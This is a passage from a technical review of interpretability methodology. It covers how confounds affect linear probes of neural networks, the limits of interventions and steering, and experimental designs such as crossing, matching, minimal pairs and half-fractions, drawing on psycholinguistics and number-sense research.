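| Pretrained | Varied | 82.9% | 79.5% | 76.1% |
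| Pretrained | Constant | 82.8% | 78.8% | 75.5% |
| Random | Varied | 63.8% | 68.5% | 63.9% |
| Random | Constant | 63.1% | 69.1% | 63.8% |

The word vectors made far more difference than the training data. The pretrained vectors came from GloVe, a method that learns a vector for each word from large amounts of text. Replacing them with random vectors lowered the tense probe's score by about 20 points. A researcher who probed only the network in the first row might have concluded that inference training had produced information that was mostly in the word vectors already.

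This experiment is weaker evidence about relevance than it appears. Nobody knows how much tense helps on the full MultiNLI dataset, and if it hardly helps, the two versions should give similar scores anyway. A network trained only on past-tense sentences also has no opportunity to learn to ignore tense. *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) found that image networks became insensitive to irrelevant features only when those features were available during training. The control was also slightly imperfect, because the automatic tense labels agreed with an established benchmark only 89% of the time.

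Ravichander and colleagues' synthetic experiment avoids these problems. Each item was a pair of strings made of the letters *a* and *b*, and the network had to report whether both strings began with the same letter. The researchers then inserted a *c* after the first letter of some strings and probed for it.

| Where the researchers inserted *c* | Relation to the correct answer | Probe accuracy |
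|---|---|---|
| A random half of the strings | None | 90.3% |
| First strings that began with *a* | None, but related to another property | 93.6% |
| All strings that began with *a* | Partial clue | 91.1% |
| Both strings of every matching pair | Complete clue | 100% |

The network solved the task perfectly in all four versions, and chance accuracy for the probe was about 50%. Even when *c* was random noise, the probe decoded it correctly from the network nine times out of ten. The researchers also trained the network to hide *c* from a second classifier, but in the noise version a fresh classifier still decoded it correctly at least 94% of the time. Networks with smaller hidden layers retained less information about *c*, so spare capacity may partly explain why the network kept it.

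Ravichander and colleagues identify two confounds in probing studies. One is incidental encoding, where a network retains information about a property that its task does not require. The other is interaction between training tasks. For example, a researcher may attribute a property to later training when it came from the pretrained word vectors.

### Making the same property relevant or irrelevant

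In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) directly controlled which properties were relevant to the task. They generated 100,000 images by combining ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, with 100 versions of each combination. They trained separate image networks to name the shape, the texture or the colour, while the other two properties varied independently of the answer, so shape was relevant for one network and irrelevant for two others. They then used linear probes to test all the networks for all three properties.

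The researchers also probed untrained networks. Probes decoded colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early image network, and decoded shape and texture well above chance. Random weights still pass on much of the information in an image. On a second dataset, in which small letters formed a large letter, probes of the same layer identified either letter with over 60% accuracy, where chance was 4.3%.

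Training raised probe accuracy for the relevant property unless that accuracy was already at its maximum. It lowered probe accuracy for irrelevant properties, but not to chance. *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models* (2024) reports consistent results in networks trained on memory tasks. Probes recovered both relevant and irrelevant features, and the relevant ones were more clearly separated.

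A property's relevance to the task therefore affects how well it can be decoded, but correlation with the answer is usually not enough to improve decoding. When Hermann and Lampinen made colour partly predictive of shape, a network trained on shape generally represented colour no better than an untrained network did. Colour became slightly more decodable than before training only when the two matched in 90% of images.

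A network can even rely on a less useful property instead of a more useful one. Hermann and Lampinen trained a small network on labels that an easy property and a hard one each partly predicted. The hard property again depended on whether a sum was odd or even, and it matched the label on 90% of items. When the easy property matched the label on 80%, the network relied mainly on the easy one. Probes could recover the hard property reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did little better. The easy property was fairly decodable even when it had no relation to the label. Failing to decode a property therefore does not show that it was useless for the task.

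### Which networks to compare

To attribute decodability to task relevance, a researcher needs at least three networks with the same architecture: one trained on a task that requires the property, one trained on a task that does not, and one untrained. The property should vary in both training sets, and the probing stimuli should be the same for all three. If the probe accuracies are R, I and U respectively, then

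R − U = (R − I) + (I − U)

R − I estimates the effect of relevance, and I − U is the change that training produces even when the property is irrelevant. In Hermann and Lampinen's images, I − U was usually negative, so comparing the relevant network only with the untrained one would understate the effect of relevance. In the extreme case of colour in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, U was already 100%, so R could not exceed it, and relevance could show an effect only if I fell below 100%.

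Training all three versions of a large language model is usually too expensive. A researcher can instead fine-tune two copies of a pretrained model, one on each task, and use the original as the baseline. This measures what fine-tuning adds, but it can't show why pretraining produced the property. A positive R − I also doesn't show that later layers use the property at the point where the probe found it. Showing this requires an intervention, in which the researcher changes the activations and observes the output.

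### What interventions add

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probes and interventions in a vision transformer that counts objects. The network divides an image into patches, gathers information from them into a summary token, and uses that token to produce its answer. In the final layers, probes read the total count from the object patches with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those patches' activations in a one-object image with activations from a two-object image did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes on the same patches did poorly, but the same replacement changed the answer from one to two. A plausible explanation is that the summary token has already collected what it needs by the final layers. However, copying a patch's activations transfers all the information in them, so the intervention shows where the network uses information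 from the patches, but not whether that information is the count.

Researchers can test whether a model needs a property by removing that property from the model's activations. In amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, researchers train a probe for the property, delete the probe's direction from the activations, train another probe on what remains, and repeat. They then check whether the model's performance falls further than it does after deleting the same number of random directions. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), Elazar and colleagues concluded that ordinary probe accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance to the task.

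Many studies delete only one direction as a shortcut. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) explains why this fails, using the example of a network that stores a value y twice, as h = (y, y). Deleting the first copy disables a probe that reads it, but a new probe can read the second. If later layers use the first copy, performance collapses even though the second copy still contains y. If they use the second, performance does not change, even though the network needs y.

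Jiang found both patterns in small networks trained to track a changing state, such as whether a string so far contains an odd number of 1s. On that task and a permutation task, deleting a single direction reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%. Repeated deletion, up to 100 of the 128 dimensions, removed between 78% and 98% of above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while random deletions of the same size removed at most 4%. In one run of the tenth combination, deleting 23 directions left a new probe near chance but did not reduce the network's accuracy, so the network did not need the property at that layer even though it had been readable there.

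An intervention can also fail because of how the researcher trained the probe. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, analyse linear probes for continuous quantities. Suppose z is the activation along one principal component and f is the target, both measured from their averages. The probe's weight on that component is

w = cov(z, f) / (σ² + λ/n)

where σ² is the variance of z, n is the number of items and λ is the penalty on large weights. Without a penalty, a component that barely varies can receive an enormous weight because of a trace of covariance with the target.

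Emneby and colleagues tested this on birth years in Llama-2-7B by replacing one person's activation along the probe direction with another's and checking whether the model's predicted decade of birth moved towards the second person's. The unpenalised probe fitted its training data best, but its mean squared error in this test was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A probe with a penalty chosen to give the best intervention result reduced the error to 7.1. Testing on held-out items revealed the unpenalised probe's weakness in Llama but not in a small transformer, where it predicted new items better than the penalised probe even though intervening along its direction had almost no effect on the output.

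Probe directions can also combine features that a model uses with features that it does not. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B while the model was under instructions to answer factual questions wrongly. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into features, then made two rankings, one by alignment with the probe and one by how strongly the model's answer responded to each feature. Only 11% to 14% of the top features appeared on both lists. Deleting these shared features changed 13% to 27% of answers, compared with about 6% for the same number of features found only on the probe's list and 1% for random ones. A larger effect was to be expected, because the shared features were selected partly for their influence on the answer. When the researchers ranked features on half the statements and tested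 them on the other half, the gap narrowed, with shared features changing 12.2% of answers and probe-only features 8.5%.

### When an intervention moves two properties

An intervention cannot repair a confounded dataset if its direction comes from that dataset. Suppose that properties A and B each take the values +1 and −1 equally often, and that the activations are

h = Au + Bv + noise

Here u and v are the directions that represent A and B, and the noise is independent of both. Let r be the correlation between A and B. Among items with A = +1, the average of B is r, and among items with A = −1 it is −r. The difference between the two groups' average activations is therefore

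2u + 2rv

A researcher who adds this difference to the activations to change A also adds r times the full change in B. If B accounts for ten times as much variance as A, v is about 3.2 times as long as u, so a correlation of only 0.32 makes the two parts equally large. The model's answer may then change because of B alone. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) warns that differences between averages can include the effects of topic, writing style or length in this way.

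In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) learned a direction for neckties from photographs of celebrities, in which neckties and facial hair tend to appear together. Adding that direction in an image generator produced neckties, but also moustaches and glasses. Forcing the directions for different concepts to be at right angles largely prevented this in their examples, but it made some concepts harder to detect, most of all youth.

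Balanced data would remove the rv term, but one property might still affect the other. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that if the network's own directions for two features are not at right angles, moving along one also changes the other. A side effect therefore does not prove that the dataset was confounded, since it can come from the network.

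Removing a property carries the same risk. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to detect contradictions using only sentence pairs with the same value for negation, so it had no reason to use negation. They then applied the repeated deletion used in amnesic probing, training the negation probes on data in which negation and contradiction were correlated. At every correlation above zero that they tried, the classifier's performance fell to that of random guessing. Someone using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that the classifier had relied on negation. Comparing the result with random deletions would not reveal the mistake, because deleting random directions would probably remove less information about contradiction.

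Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, propose measuring such damage directly. They score an intervention on completeness (C), how fully it changes the intended property, and selectivity (S), how little it changes others. Its reliability is

R = 2CS / (C + S)

An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity but no completeness, so its reliability is zero. The researchers tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where the missing verb should agree with "boy", not "keys". To measure completeness and selectivity, they trained separate probes on sentences in which the subject's number and the nearby noun's number were independent, so that neither probe could rely on the wrong noun's number. No method was reliable at every layer, but changing a property to another value always worked better than trying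 to erase it.

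## How can properties be made independent by design?

Psychologists who study language faced this problem long before anyone probed a network. Frequency, length and concreteness can all affect how quickly people recognise a word, and they tend to vary together in natural vocabulary. In *Making up materials is a confounded nuisance*, Cutler (1981) asked whether psycholinguists would still be able to run any experiments by 1990. Each newly discovered influence adds a property to control, while the supply of words stays the same. Many of the psychologists' methods also work for probing, and a network can process thousands of stimuli without the fatigue that limits human participants.

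### Crossing two properties

A researcher can make two properties independent by crossing them, which means including the same number of items for every combination of their values. If A and B each have two values, there are four combinations, and a probe that reads only B does no better than chance on A. Researchers have built such a 2×2 dataset to study test awareness, a model's recognition that an input is a test. Crossing works only if all the combinations can occur and the labels are correct.

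If the researcher writes the stimuli, the cost is the work of writing them. If they come from a corpus, the cost is discarded data. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 suitable sentences:

| | B present | B absent |
|---|---|---|
| A present | 450 | 50 |
| A absent | 50 | 450 |

A and B agree on 900 of the 1,000 items, so their correlation is 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. To balance the dataset, the researcher keeps all the items in the two small cells and draws 50 at random from each of the large ones, which leaves 200 items.

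Suppose the researcher wants to know how much some measurement, such as the activation along one direction, changes with A when B stays the same. If half of n items have A and the measurement has noise with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the estimated difference is

SE = 2σ √(VIF/n), where VIF = 1/(1 − r²)

The variance inflation factor (VIF) is how many times larger the variance of the estimate becomes because A and B are correlated. For r = 0.8, it is 1/(1 − 0.64), or about 2.8.

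| Dataset | Items | Correlation | VIF | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with an adjustment for B | 1,000 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.105σ |
| Balanced subset | 200 | 0 | 1 | 0.141σ |
| New dataset with 250 items per cell | 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 0.063σ |

The original dataset is as informative about this difference as 360 crossed items. Subsampling leaves only 200, so the standard error rises by about a third. Subsampling is still useful because an ordinary probe does not adjust for B and, on the original data, can reach 90% accuracy using B alone.

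Weighting is a compromise in which the researcher keeps all 1,000 items but counts each item in the small cells nine times during training. For a simple difference between averages, this brings the standard error back to 0.105σ. But 100 unusual sentences then carry half the total weight, and a labelling mistake in one of them counts as nine mistakes.

The estimate of the probe's accuracy also becomes less precise. If the researcher holds out 20% of the items and the accuracy is about 80%, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points with 200 test items and 6.3 with 40.

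The correlation between properties may not have to be exactly zero. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain, then varied the correlation between pairs of values, such as positive sentiment and science. Probes on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B identified the concepts about equally well at correlations up to 0.5, and less well above that. However, a dataset this large contains thousands of counterexamples even when the correlation is strong, far more than a study with a few hundred items has.

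### When there are many properties

Fully crossing k two-valued properties requires 2ᵏ cells. At 50 items per cell, two properties require 200 items, five require 1,600 and ten require 51,200.

A half-fraction is a design that uses only half the cells. Code each property as +1 or −1, and keep the cells in which the product of all the properties is +1. For three properties, that leaves four cells out of eight:

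| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |

Any two of these columns are uncorrelated, so a probe for C gains nothing from reading A alone or B alone. But C always equals A × B, so C is present exactly when A and B agree. A probe that detects this agreement would score 100% on C, and no analysis of these items could distinguish it from a probe that detects C itself.

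The risk is smaller with more properties. With five, the researcher can set E = ABCD, which takes 16 cells and 800 items. A probe could then predict E from the other properties only by combining all four. The design relies on the assumption that activations rarely encode such complicated combinations.

The city statements that Marks and Tegmark used form a half-fraction when they include both ordinary and negated sentences. The three properties are truth, the presence of "not", and whether the city is in the country named. Each pair is independent, but any two properties determine the third. For example, "Paris is not in Poland" is true because the sentence contains "not" and the city and country don't match. Adding more cells could not remove this dependence, because it follows from what negation means.

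### Minimal pairs and counterbalancing

A minimal pair is two stimuli that differ only in what is needed to change the target property. The researcher takes one stimulus, makes the smallest edit that changes its label, and checks that the new label is correct. For example, replacing "Norway" with "Venezuela" in "The city of Oslo is in Norway" changes the label from true to false. Everything outside the edit stays the same, including properties the researcher never thought of. This is the main advantage of minimal pairs over matching, which controls only measured properties.

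The edit itself can still be a confound. If every false statement comes from adding "not" to a true one, a probe can detect falsehood from that word. The solution is to also add "not" to false statements, which makes them true. Likewise, if the edits swap one country for another, each country should appear equally often in true and false statements.

Counterbalancing controls for features of the presentation, such as which answer comes first. In a two-option question, the correct answer is option A for half the items and option B for the rest. With four options, the researcher can make four versions of each question, rotating the answers so that each appears once in every position. Labels can be counterbalanced too. If half the prompts ask whether a statement is true and half ask whether it is false, "yes" is no longer always the correct answer for a true statement.

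Rotation makes the dataset four times as large without adding any new questions, so all four versions of a question should go together in either the training set or the test set. Assigning positions at random requires only one version of each question but leaves some correlation by chance, typically about 1/√n for n items, which is 0.14 for 50 items and 0.03 for 1,000.

Stimulus order matters in experiments with people because one trial can influence the next. One of the two tools in *Mix and Match*, from the MRC CBU, a psychology research unit in Cambridge, shuffles trials within limits the researcher sets. Trials don't influence each other when a network receives each stimulus in a separate prompt, but order matters if several stimuli share a prompt.

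### Matching what nobody can set directly

A researcher can't easily rewrite a sentence to give it a chosen frequency, and often can't freely choose its length, but can select true and false sentences that match on these properties. To match on length, the researcher divides the range of lengths into bins and keeps equal numbers of true and false sentences from each bin. From a bin with 120 true sentences and 40 false ones, the researcher keeps 40 of each. This assumes that length differences within a bin don't matter. Narrower bins make the assumption safer but leave fewer sentences, and a bin that contains only true or only false sentences has to be dropped.

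Comparing averages is not enough, because two sets can have the same average for a property but different distributions. Boland, Bunder and Heathcote (2013), in *Picking Items for Experimental Sets*, give the example of two sets of 15 words, one with three words of each length from one to five letters and the other with only three-letter words. Both sets average three letters. A linear probe might not separate them by length, but a nonlinear probe could, and so could a linear probe if the activations represent particular lengths separately.

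Boland and colleagues compare how many items have each value, and also how many have that value or a lower one (the running total). Their example shows why comparing running totals can be better. The reference set has three words of each length from one to five letters, written (3, 3, 3, 3, 3). The sets (0, 3, 3, 3, 6) and (3, 4, 5, 0, 3) both differ from it by a total of 6, but the first replaces three one-letter words with five-letter ones, while the second makes smaller changes in length. The differences between running totals add up to 12 for the first set and 4 for the second. Running totals take longer to optimise, however. In 51 tests with a two-hour limit, the best method based on running totals found a provably optimal selection in 37% of cases, compared with 73% for the best method based on separate counts.

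Researchers often treat two sets of words as matched on length if a significance test finds no significant difference. *A common misapplication of statistical inference* (2016) calls this procedure conceptually misguided and prone to error. Suppose two sets of 20 words differ by one letter on average and word length has a standard deviation of two letters. The p-value is about 0.12, so the sets would pass as matched. Yet if lengths are roughly normal, a classifier that uses only length would be right about 60% of the time. Matching depends on how much these particular stimuli differ, whereas a significance test is used to draw inferences about the larger population they came from.

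### Software that selects stimuli

*LexOPS* (Taylor, Beith and Sereno, 2020) describes a free program that combines crossing and matching. One example crosses concreteness with how common a word's letter pairs are, while keeping word length identical and frequency similar. The program first draws a random word from one of the four cells. It then looks in each of the other three for unused words that match it closely enough, and draws one from each. If any cell has no match, the program discards the attempt and tries another word. It repeats this, changing the starting cell, until every cell has 50 words. Anyone with the code and its random seed can recreate the list, and a different seed produces a new list for a replication.

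The tolerance in the example is looser than it looks. Words may differ from the starting word by 0.2 on the Zipf scale, which is logarithmic, so a word can be about 1.6 times as frequent as the starting word. Two words matched to the same starting word can differ by 0.4, or a factor of 2.5. Rotating the starting cell keeps these differences from building up in one direction, and the program can also require all the words to match one another. Taylor and colleagues warn that the program works less well when the properties are highly correlated, as concreteness and imageability are, because too few words fit the unusual cells.

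Other programs improve a whole set at once. *SOS! An algorithm and software for the stochastic optimization of stimuli* (2012) formalises what researchers do by hand. SOS starts from a random selection and swaps items to reduce a total penalty for mismatches. It uses simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse selection early in the search to avoid getting stuck. Some rules are absolute, such as excluding all rare words, while breaking others only adds to the penalty. SOS is flexible but doesn't guarantee the best selection. Match, the other Cambridge tool, searches for closely matched groups of items and can find the best selection, though this can take an extremely long time.

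Even closely matched word sets can give misleading results, depending on how the words are selected. Liben-Nowell, Strand and colleagues (2019), in *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets*, analysed how accurately people recognised 1,081 spoken words through background noise. They looked for pairs of 50-word sets, one high and one low on some property, that matched on the relevant control properties to within 0.05 standard deviations. By using the recognition scores to choose the words, they could make the same property appear to help or hinder recognition. When they instead selected matched sets at random, these small sets often failed to show effects that were present in the full list.

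Researchers should therefore fix the selection rule before seeing any probe scores, then draw several matched subsets and report results for all of them. Small subsets also make less sense when testing networks than when testing people, since running another thousand words through a network takes very little compute.

### Why one value of a nuisance property is not enough

Holding a property constant is simpler than crossing it with the others. A researcher who worries that negation is a confound can use only sentences without "not". Negation then cannot help the probe during training, but the result may not apply to negated sentences.

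The reason is that activations may encode combinations of properties. Code A and B as +1 and −1, and suppose that

h = Au + Bv + ABw + noise

Here u, v and w are directions at right angles to one another. The third term encodes the exclusive-or of A and B, because AB is −1 only when exactly one of them is present.

If B is +1 in every training item, AB equals A, so the dataset confounds A with the exclusive-or, and a probe based on the difference between averages has the direction u + w. When B is −1, the w term changes sign, and the probe's score, leaving out the noise, is A(‖u‖² − ‖w‖²). As with any two confounded properties, the result depends on which direction is longer. If w is as long as u, accuracy falls to chance, and if w is longer, the ranking reverses. Crossing A and B in training makes AB average zero at both values of A, so w drops out of the difference. The table gives the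 accuracies when the noise in every direction has a standard deviation half the length of u.

| Length of w relative to u | Trained at B = +1, tested at B = +1 | Trained at B = +1, tested at B = −1 | Trained on crossed data, tested at either value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.5 | 98.7% | 91.0% | 97.7% |
| 1 | 99.8% | 50.0% | 97.7% |
| 1.5 | Nearly 100% | 8.3% | 97.7% |

A probe trained at one value of a property looks better than a probe trained on crossed data as long as the test items share that value, so relying on the usual held-out test would lead researchers to choose the wrong design.

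*Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a failure that fits this pattern. Levinstein and Herrmann found that truth probes did badly on negated statements, even after training on all the corresponding positive ones and some other negated ones. They concluded that the probes had probably learned something that only correlates with truth in the training data. One such property is the exclusive-or of truth and negation, though the failure alone does not show that the probes learned it.

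### Do language models encode exclusive-ors?

How much this matters depends on how long w is in real models, which researchers debated online in late 2023 and early 2024. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind had argued that a language model that linearly represents two properties may also linearly represent their exclusive-or, even without an obvious use for it, though he did not claim that this held for all properties. Marks (2024) set out to refute the idea in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* but ended up supporting it.

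Marks put "Alice:" before half of the city statements and "Bob:" before the other half, giving each statement and its negation the same name. The test property was true if a statement began with Alice or contained "not", but not both. A model has no obvious need for this property, but linear probes on layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B detected it almost perfectly. They still detected it after Marks subtracted separate averages from the activations for negated and unnegated statements, which stopped linear probes from detecting negation itself. Changing the position of the names, or using unrelated pairs of words such as "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed", gave similar results.

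Other participants in the discussion of *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* got weaker results. One used a different model and combined the Alice and Bob prefixes with the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Probes detected each property with over 90% accuracy, but their exclusive-or with at most 75%. A probe that detects "A or B" would also score 75%, because "A or B" agrees with the exclusive-or on three of the four combinations. Another participant reported that probes on Pythia-70M exceeded 75% only in the last layer and at one point in training.

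Marks's main objection was that probes often work on new kinds of data. A truth probe trained on Alice's statements transferred well to Bob's, though probes transferred less well from unnegated to negated statements. If exclusive-ors were as prominent as the properties that make them up, the probe trained on Alice's statements should have been at chance on Bob's. Shah answered that the basic properties are more prominent, so w is shorter than u. Marks's data fit this. Negation lay along the first principal component and the speaker's name along the third, but their exclusive-or became visible only from about the sixth onwards.

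The participants disagreed more about why networks contain exclusive-ors. They may be a by-product of using the same parts of a network to help compute both A and B. The presence of B would then slightly change how the network represents A, and a probe can detect that change. Exclusive-ors may also be useful, because a later layer that receives A, B and their exclusive-or can compute any yes-or-no function of A and B with a weighted sum. A third possibility is that a large network contains so many random combinations that some match the exclusive-or by chance. When Marks tested this by shuffling the model's weights, probes did no better than the 75% baseline. Fabien Roger, another participant, found readable exclusive-ors in small random networks, but only when the input contained many copies of each property.

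Work on small networks supports the by-product explanation. If properties a and b are coded as 0 or 1, their exclusive-or is a + b − 2ab, so a linear probe can read it whenever it can read a, b and "a and b". *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) constructs a one-layer network that computes "and" for every pair in a large set of properties, using the same neurons for many pairs. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on this task and found that every neuron contributed to every output. The same neurons can also compute the exclusive-or with different output weights.

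A probe needs larger weights to read the exclusive-or of two inputs than to read one input. Using the simplified responses Newgas gives for four groups of neurons, the squared group weights add up to about 267 for the exclusive-or and about 46 for one input. A probe with a penalty on large weights will therefore tend to use the basic property when both fit the training data. This may partly explain why probes transfer as well as they do.

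Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, argues more generally that in vision models, any sufficiently rich set of features, even a random one, lets a linear probe succeed. That a probe can read an exclusive-or is therefore weak evidence that the model computes it for a purpose. For dataset design, the purpose matters less than the length of w. The evidence suggests that w is often short but not always negligible, and crossing removes the problem without the need to measure w.

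### What balancing can break

Splitting a balanced dataset into training and test sets can also produce misleading results. Suppose the dataset contains ten statements about India, five true and five false. If the training set gets five true and three false statements, the two left for testing are both false. A probe that has learned to associate India with truth gets both wrong. Participants in the exclusive-or discussion suggested that this was why some of Marks's probes on the shuffled model scored below 50%. Keeping all the statements about a country on the same side of the split avoids the problem, provided that each country has as many true statements as false ones.

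Matching can introduce a confound that was not there before. Suppose a researcher matches true and false statements on the probability that a language model assigns to them. Suppose also that this probability rises both with truth and with the fame of the city:

log probability = 2T + F

T is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, and F measures fame. If a true and a false statement have the same probability, F must be 2 units lower for the true one. The matched dataset then contains true statements about obscure cities and false statements about famous ones, even if truth and fame were originally independent. Matching is safer for properties that the target does not influence. Researchers who must match on a property like probability should check which other properties now differ between the classes.

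Crossing often requires unnatural stimuli. In the 1,000-item example, the two small cells made up 10% of the corpus but make up half of the balanced subset. If A and B usually occur together, text in those cells may have high surprisal under the network, and surprisal then tracks whether exactly one of A and B is present. Surprisal is still balanced across the two values of A overall, but among items with B, the ones without A have higher surprisal.

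Filling rare cells by rewriting existing text can introduce a new confound. If the true sentences come from an encyclopedia and a language model rewrites them to make the false ones, only the false sentences will have the model's punctuation and typical phrasing. A fairer procedure is to have the model rewrite both classes, changing the meaning only in the false class. This makes the whole dataset less natural, and the researcher still needs to check whether the two kinds of rewriting introduce different patterns into the text.

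### An application: when did the model learn this?

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, combined several of these methods to test whether a model's activations encode when it learned about something. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six datasets in sequence, each with questions and answers about different famous people. A probe could then distinguish people in the first dataset from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, including people it had not been trained on.

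The researchers replaced every name with a random alias, so the model could not use what it already knew about Cleopatra to identify her dataset. All the aliases in a dataset had the same number of tokens, and every test question in an experiment used the same template. Probe accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers trained the model on all the data mixed together or probed it without fine-tuning.

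Random aliases can't control for what training itself does to the activations. Recently learned material might produce larger activations or more confident answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this in a version with two training stages. They chose six statistics of the activations, including length and maximum, and seven statistics of the model's output scores, including entropy, a measure of uncertainty. They divided each activation statistic into bins and kept equal numbers of early and late items in every combination of bins. This balances combinations such as "long and with a high maximum", which matching each statistic separately might miss. They balanced the output statistics in the same way, but separately from the activation statistics.

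Six statistics with 15 bins each give 15⁶ combinations, or about 11.4 million, far more than the 12,800 training items. Balancing drops any item that has no counterpart from the other stage in the same combination. A probe trained on the remaining items might do worse only because it has fewer examples. The researchers therefore trained a second probe on a random subset of the same size and a third on all the data, and tested all three on the same held-out items. The difference in performance between the probes trained on the balanced and random subsets shows the effect of balancing itself.

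For the activation statistics, the gap was small or absent at most of the last ten token positions and clear at two or three. Balancing the output statistics affected the same positions, somewhat more strongly. At another position, the activations had the same overall length for both stages, yet probes still reached about 70% accuracy. The researchers also sampled 20 continuations from each position and balanced measures of confidence and variety based on them. This lowered accuracy by several percentage points at most positions but left most of the signal.

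These results make it unlikely that any one of the measured statistics explains the whole effect, but they are weaker evidence that the signal represents time. Because the researchers balanced the two groups of statistics separately, a combination of activation size and confidence could still differ between stages. Balancing all 13 statistics together, with 15 bins each, would require about 2 × 10¹⁵ combinations of bins. In their other experiments, training on one dataset for 15 passes instead of five moved its activations further towards the "recent" end. The main experiment held the amount of training constant. Varying the amount and order of training independently would show how much of the direction reflects each.

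The researchers crossed people with training stages in a separate experiment. Every person appeared in both stages, with different questions in each, and the probe had to identify the stage in which a particular question had appeared. Its accuracy was only about 60%. This task is different and probably harder, but the result suggests that the strong signal reflects when the model encountered a person much more than when it encountered a particular fact.

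### Designing a comparison between concepts

The same logic applies when a researcher wants to know why probes recover some concepts better than others. Each item in the design is then a concept with its own probing dataset, and the properties to cross are simplicity, frequency, cardinality and task relevance. Two levels of each property give 16 cells, so five concepts per cell would require 80 concepts. A half-fraction design uses half the cells and requires only 40 concepts, but it can't separate the effect of each property from the three-way interaction of the others.

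The sample size is the number of concepts. As *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* points out, evidence that a model represents one feature linearly does not justify the same claim about another, and features with the same name may differ between datasets. Suppose that probe accuracy varies between otherwise similar concepts with a standard deviation of τ, for reasons nobody has measured. If a researcher compares two groups with K concepts in total and m test items per concept, the standard error of the difference is

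SE = 2 √((τ² + s²/m)/K)

Here s is the standard deviation for a single item, which is 40 percentage points when accuracy is 80%. With τ = 5 points, the formula gives these results:

| Concepts | Test items per concept | Total test items | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 7.3 points |
| 2 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 7.1 points |
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 2.4 points |
| 40 | 1,000 | 40,000 | 1.6 points |

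Collecting ten times as many items for the same two concepts barely reduces the standard error, while spreading the original 2,000 items over 40 concepts reduces it by two-thirds. With only two concepts, the standard error would be large, and a researcher couldn't calculate it because they couldn't estimate τ. Each concept also needs enough items to train its probe, which the table doesn't account for.

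Some properties are easier to vary than others. A researcher can vary frequency while keeping the computation almost the same. In the word list that Boland and colleagues used, "doctor" has a frequency of 100 and "pemmican" has a frequency of 1, but detecting either word in a sentence is the same kind of task. Regrouping values changes cardinality, for example by asking for the half of the year instead of the month, although this may also change how hard the property is to compute. Simplicity is the hardest to vary, because there is no agreed way to measure how much computation a concept takes in a large model.

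Natural concepts also include few that are simple but rare or complex but common, since simple concepts tend to be common. If 40 concepts fell into the four combinations of simplicity and frequency in the same proportions as the 1,000 sentences, the cells would hold 18, 2, 2 and 18, and a balanced subset would contain only eight concepts.

A researcher who can train networks can do better by varying the property within each concept. Hermann and Lampinen did this for task relevance by training separate networks for shape, texture and colour. Comparing shape in one network with shape in another cancels the stable differences between concepts, much as a minimal pair cancels differences between sentences. The researcher could vary frequency the same way by training several models on altered text. In a finished language model, each concept has a single training history, so the researcher can only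 choose which concepts to compare.

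## What can be done when properties cannot be varied independently?

Crossing and matching require items on which the target property and the confound disagree. Sometimes arithmetic rules such items out. If a picture contains n dots of equal size, then

total area = n × dot area

The number of dots in a picture can't vary while both the area of each dot and their total area stay fixed. A researcher who adds dots has to either shrink them or let the total area grow, and drawing more pictures doesn't remove this constraint. Psychologists have long faced this problem in studying the number sense, the ability of people and animals to judge roughly how many things they see without counting. It also affects claims that image networks contain number detectors.

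### Separating number from area

DeWind (2014), in *The Neural Basis of the Number Sense*, a doctoral thesis, developed a way to work out which of eleven features of a dot picture a response depends on. He and his colleagues published the method as a paper in 2015. It uses logarithms, which turn the product above into a sum, and describes each picture by three coordinates:

log number = log(total area) − log(dot area)

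log size = log(total area) + log(dot area)

log spacing = log(field area) + log(sparsity)

Field area is the area of the region that contains the dots, and sparsity is the field area per dot. Size increases when the dots grow but their number stays the same, and spacing increases when they spread out. A researcher can set number, size and spacing independently, and the other features are weighted sums of these three. *A visual sense of number emerges from divisive normalization* (Park, Huber and Serences, 2022) lists the weights.

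| Feature (logarithm) | Weight on log number | Weight on log size | Weight on log spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total area | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Dot area | −½ | ½ | 0 |
| Total perimeter | ¾ | ¼ | 0 |
| Field area | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Sparsity | −½ | 0 | ½ |

*A neural basis for the visual sense of number and its development* describes a study that used this design to show children and adults pictures of 8, 11, 16, 23 or 32 dots. When number rises from 8 to 32 at constant size, total area doubles and dot area halves.

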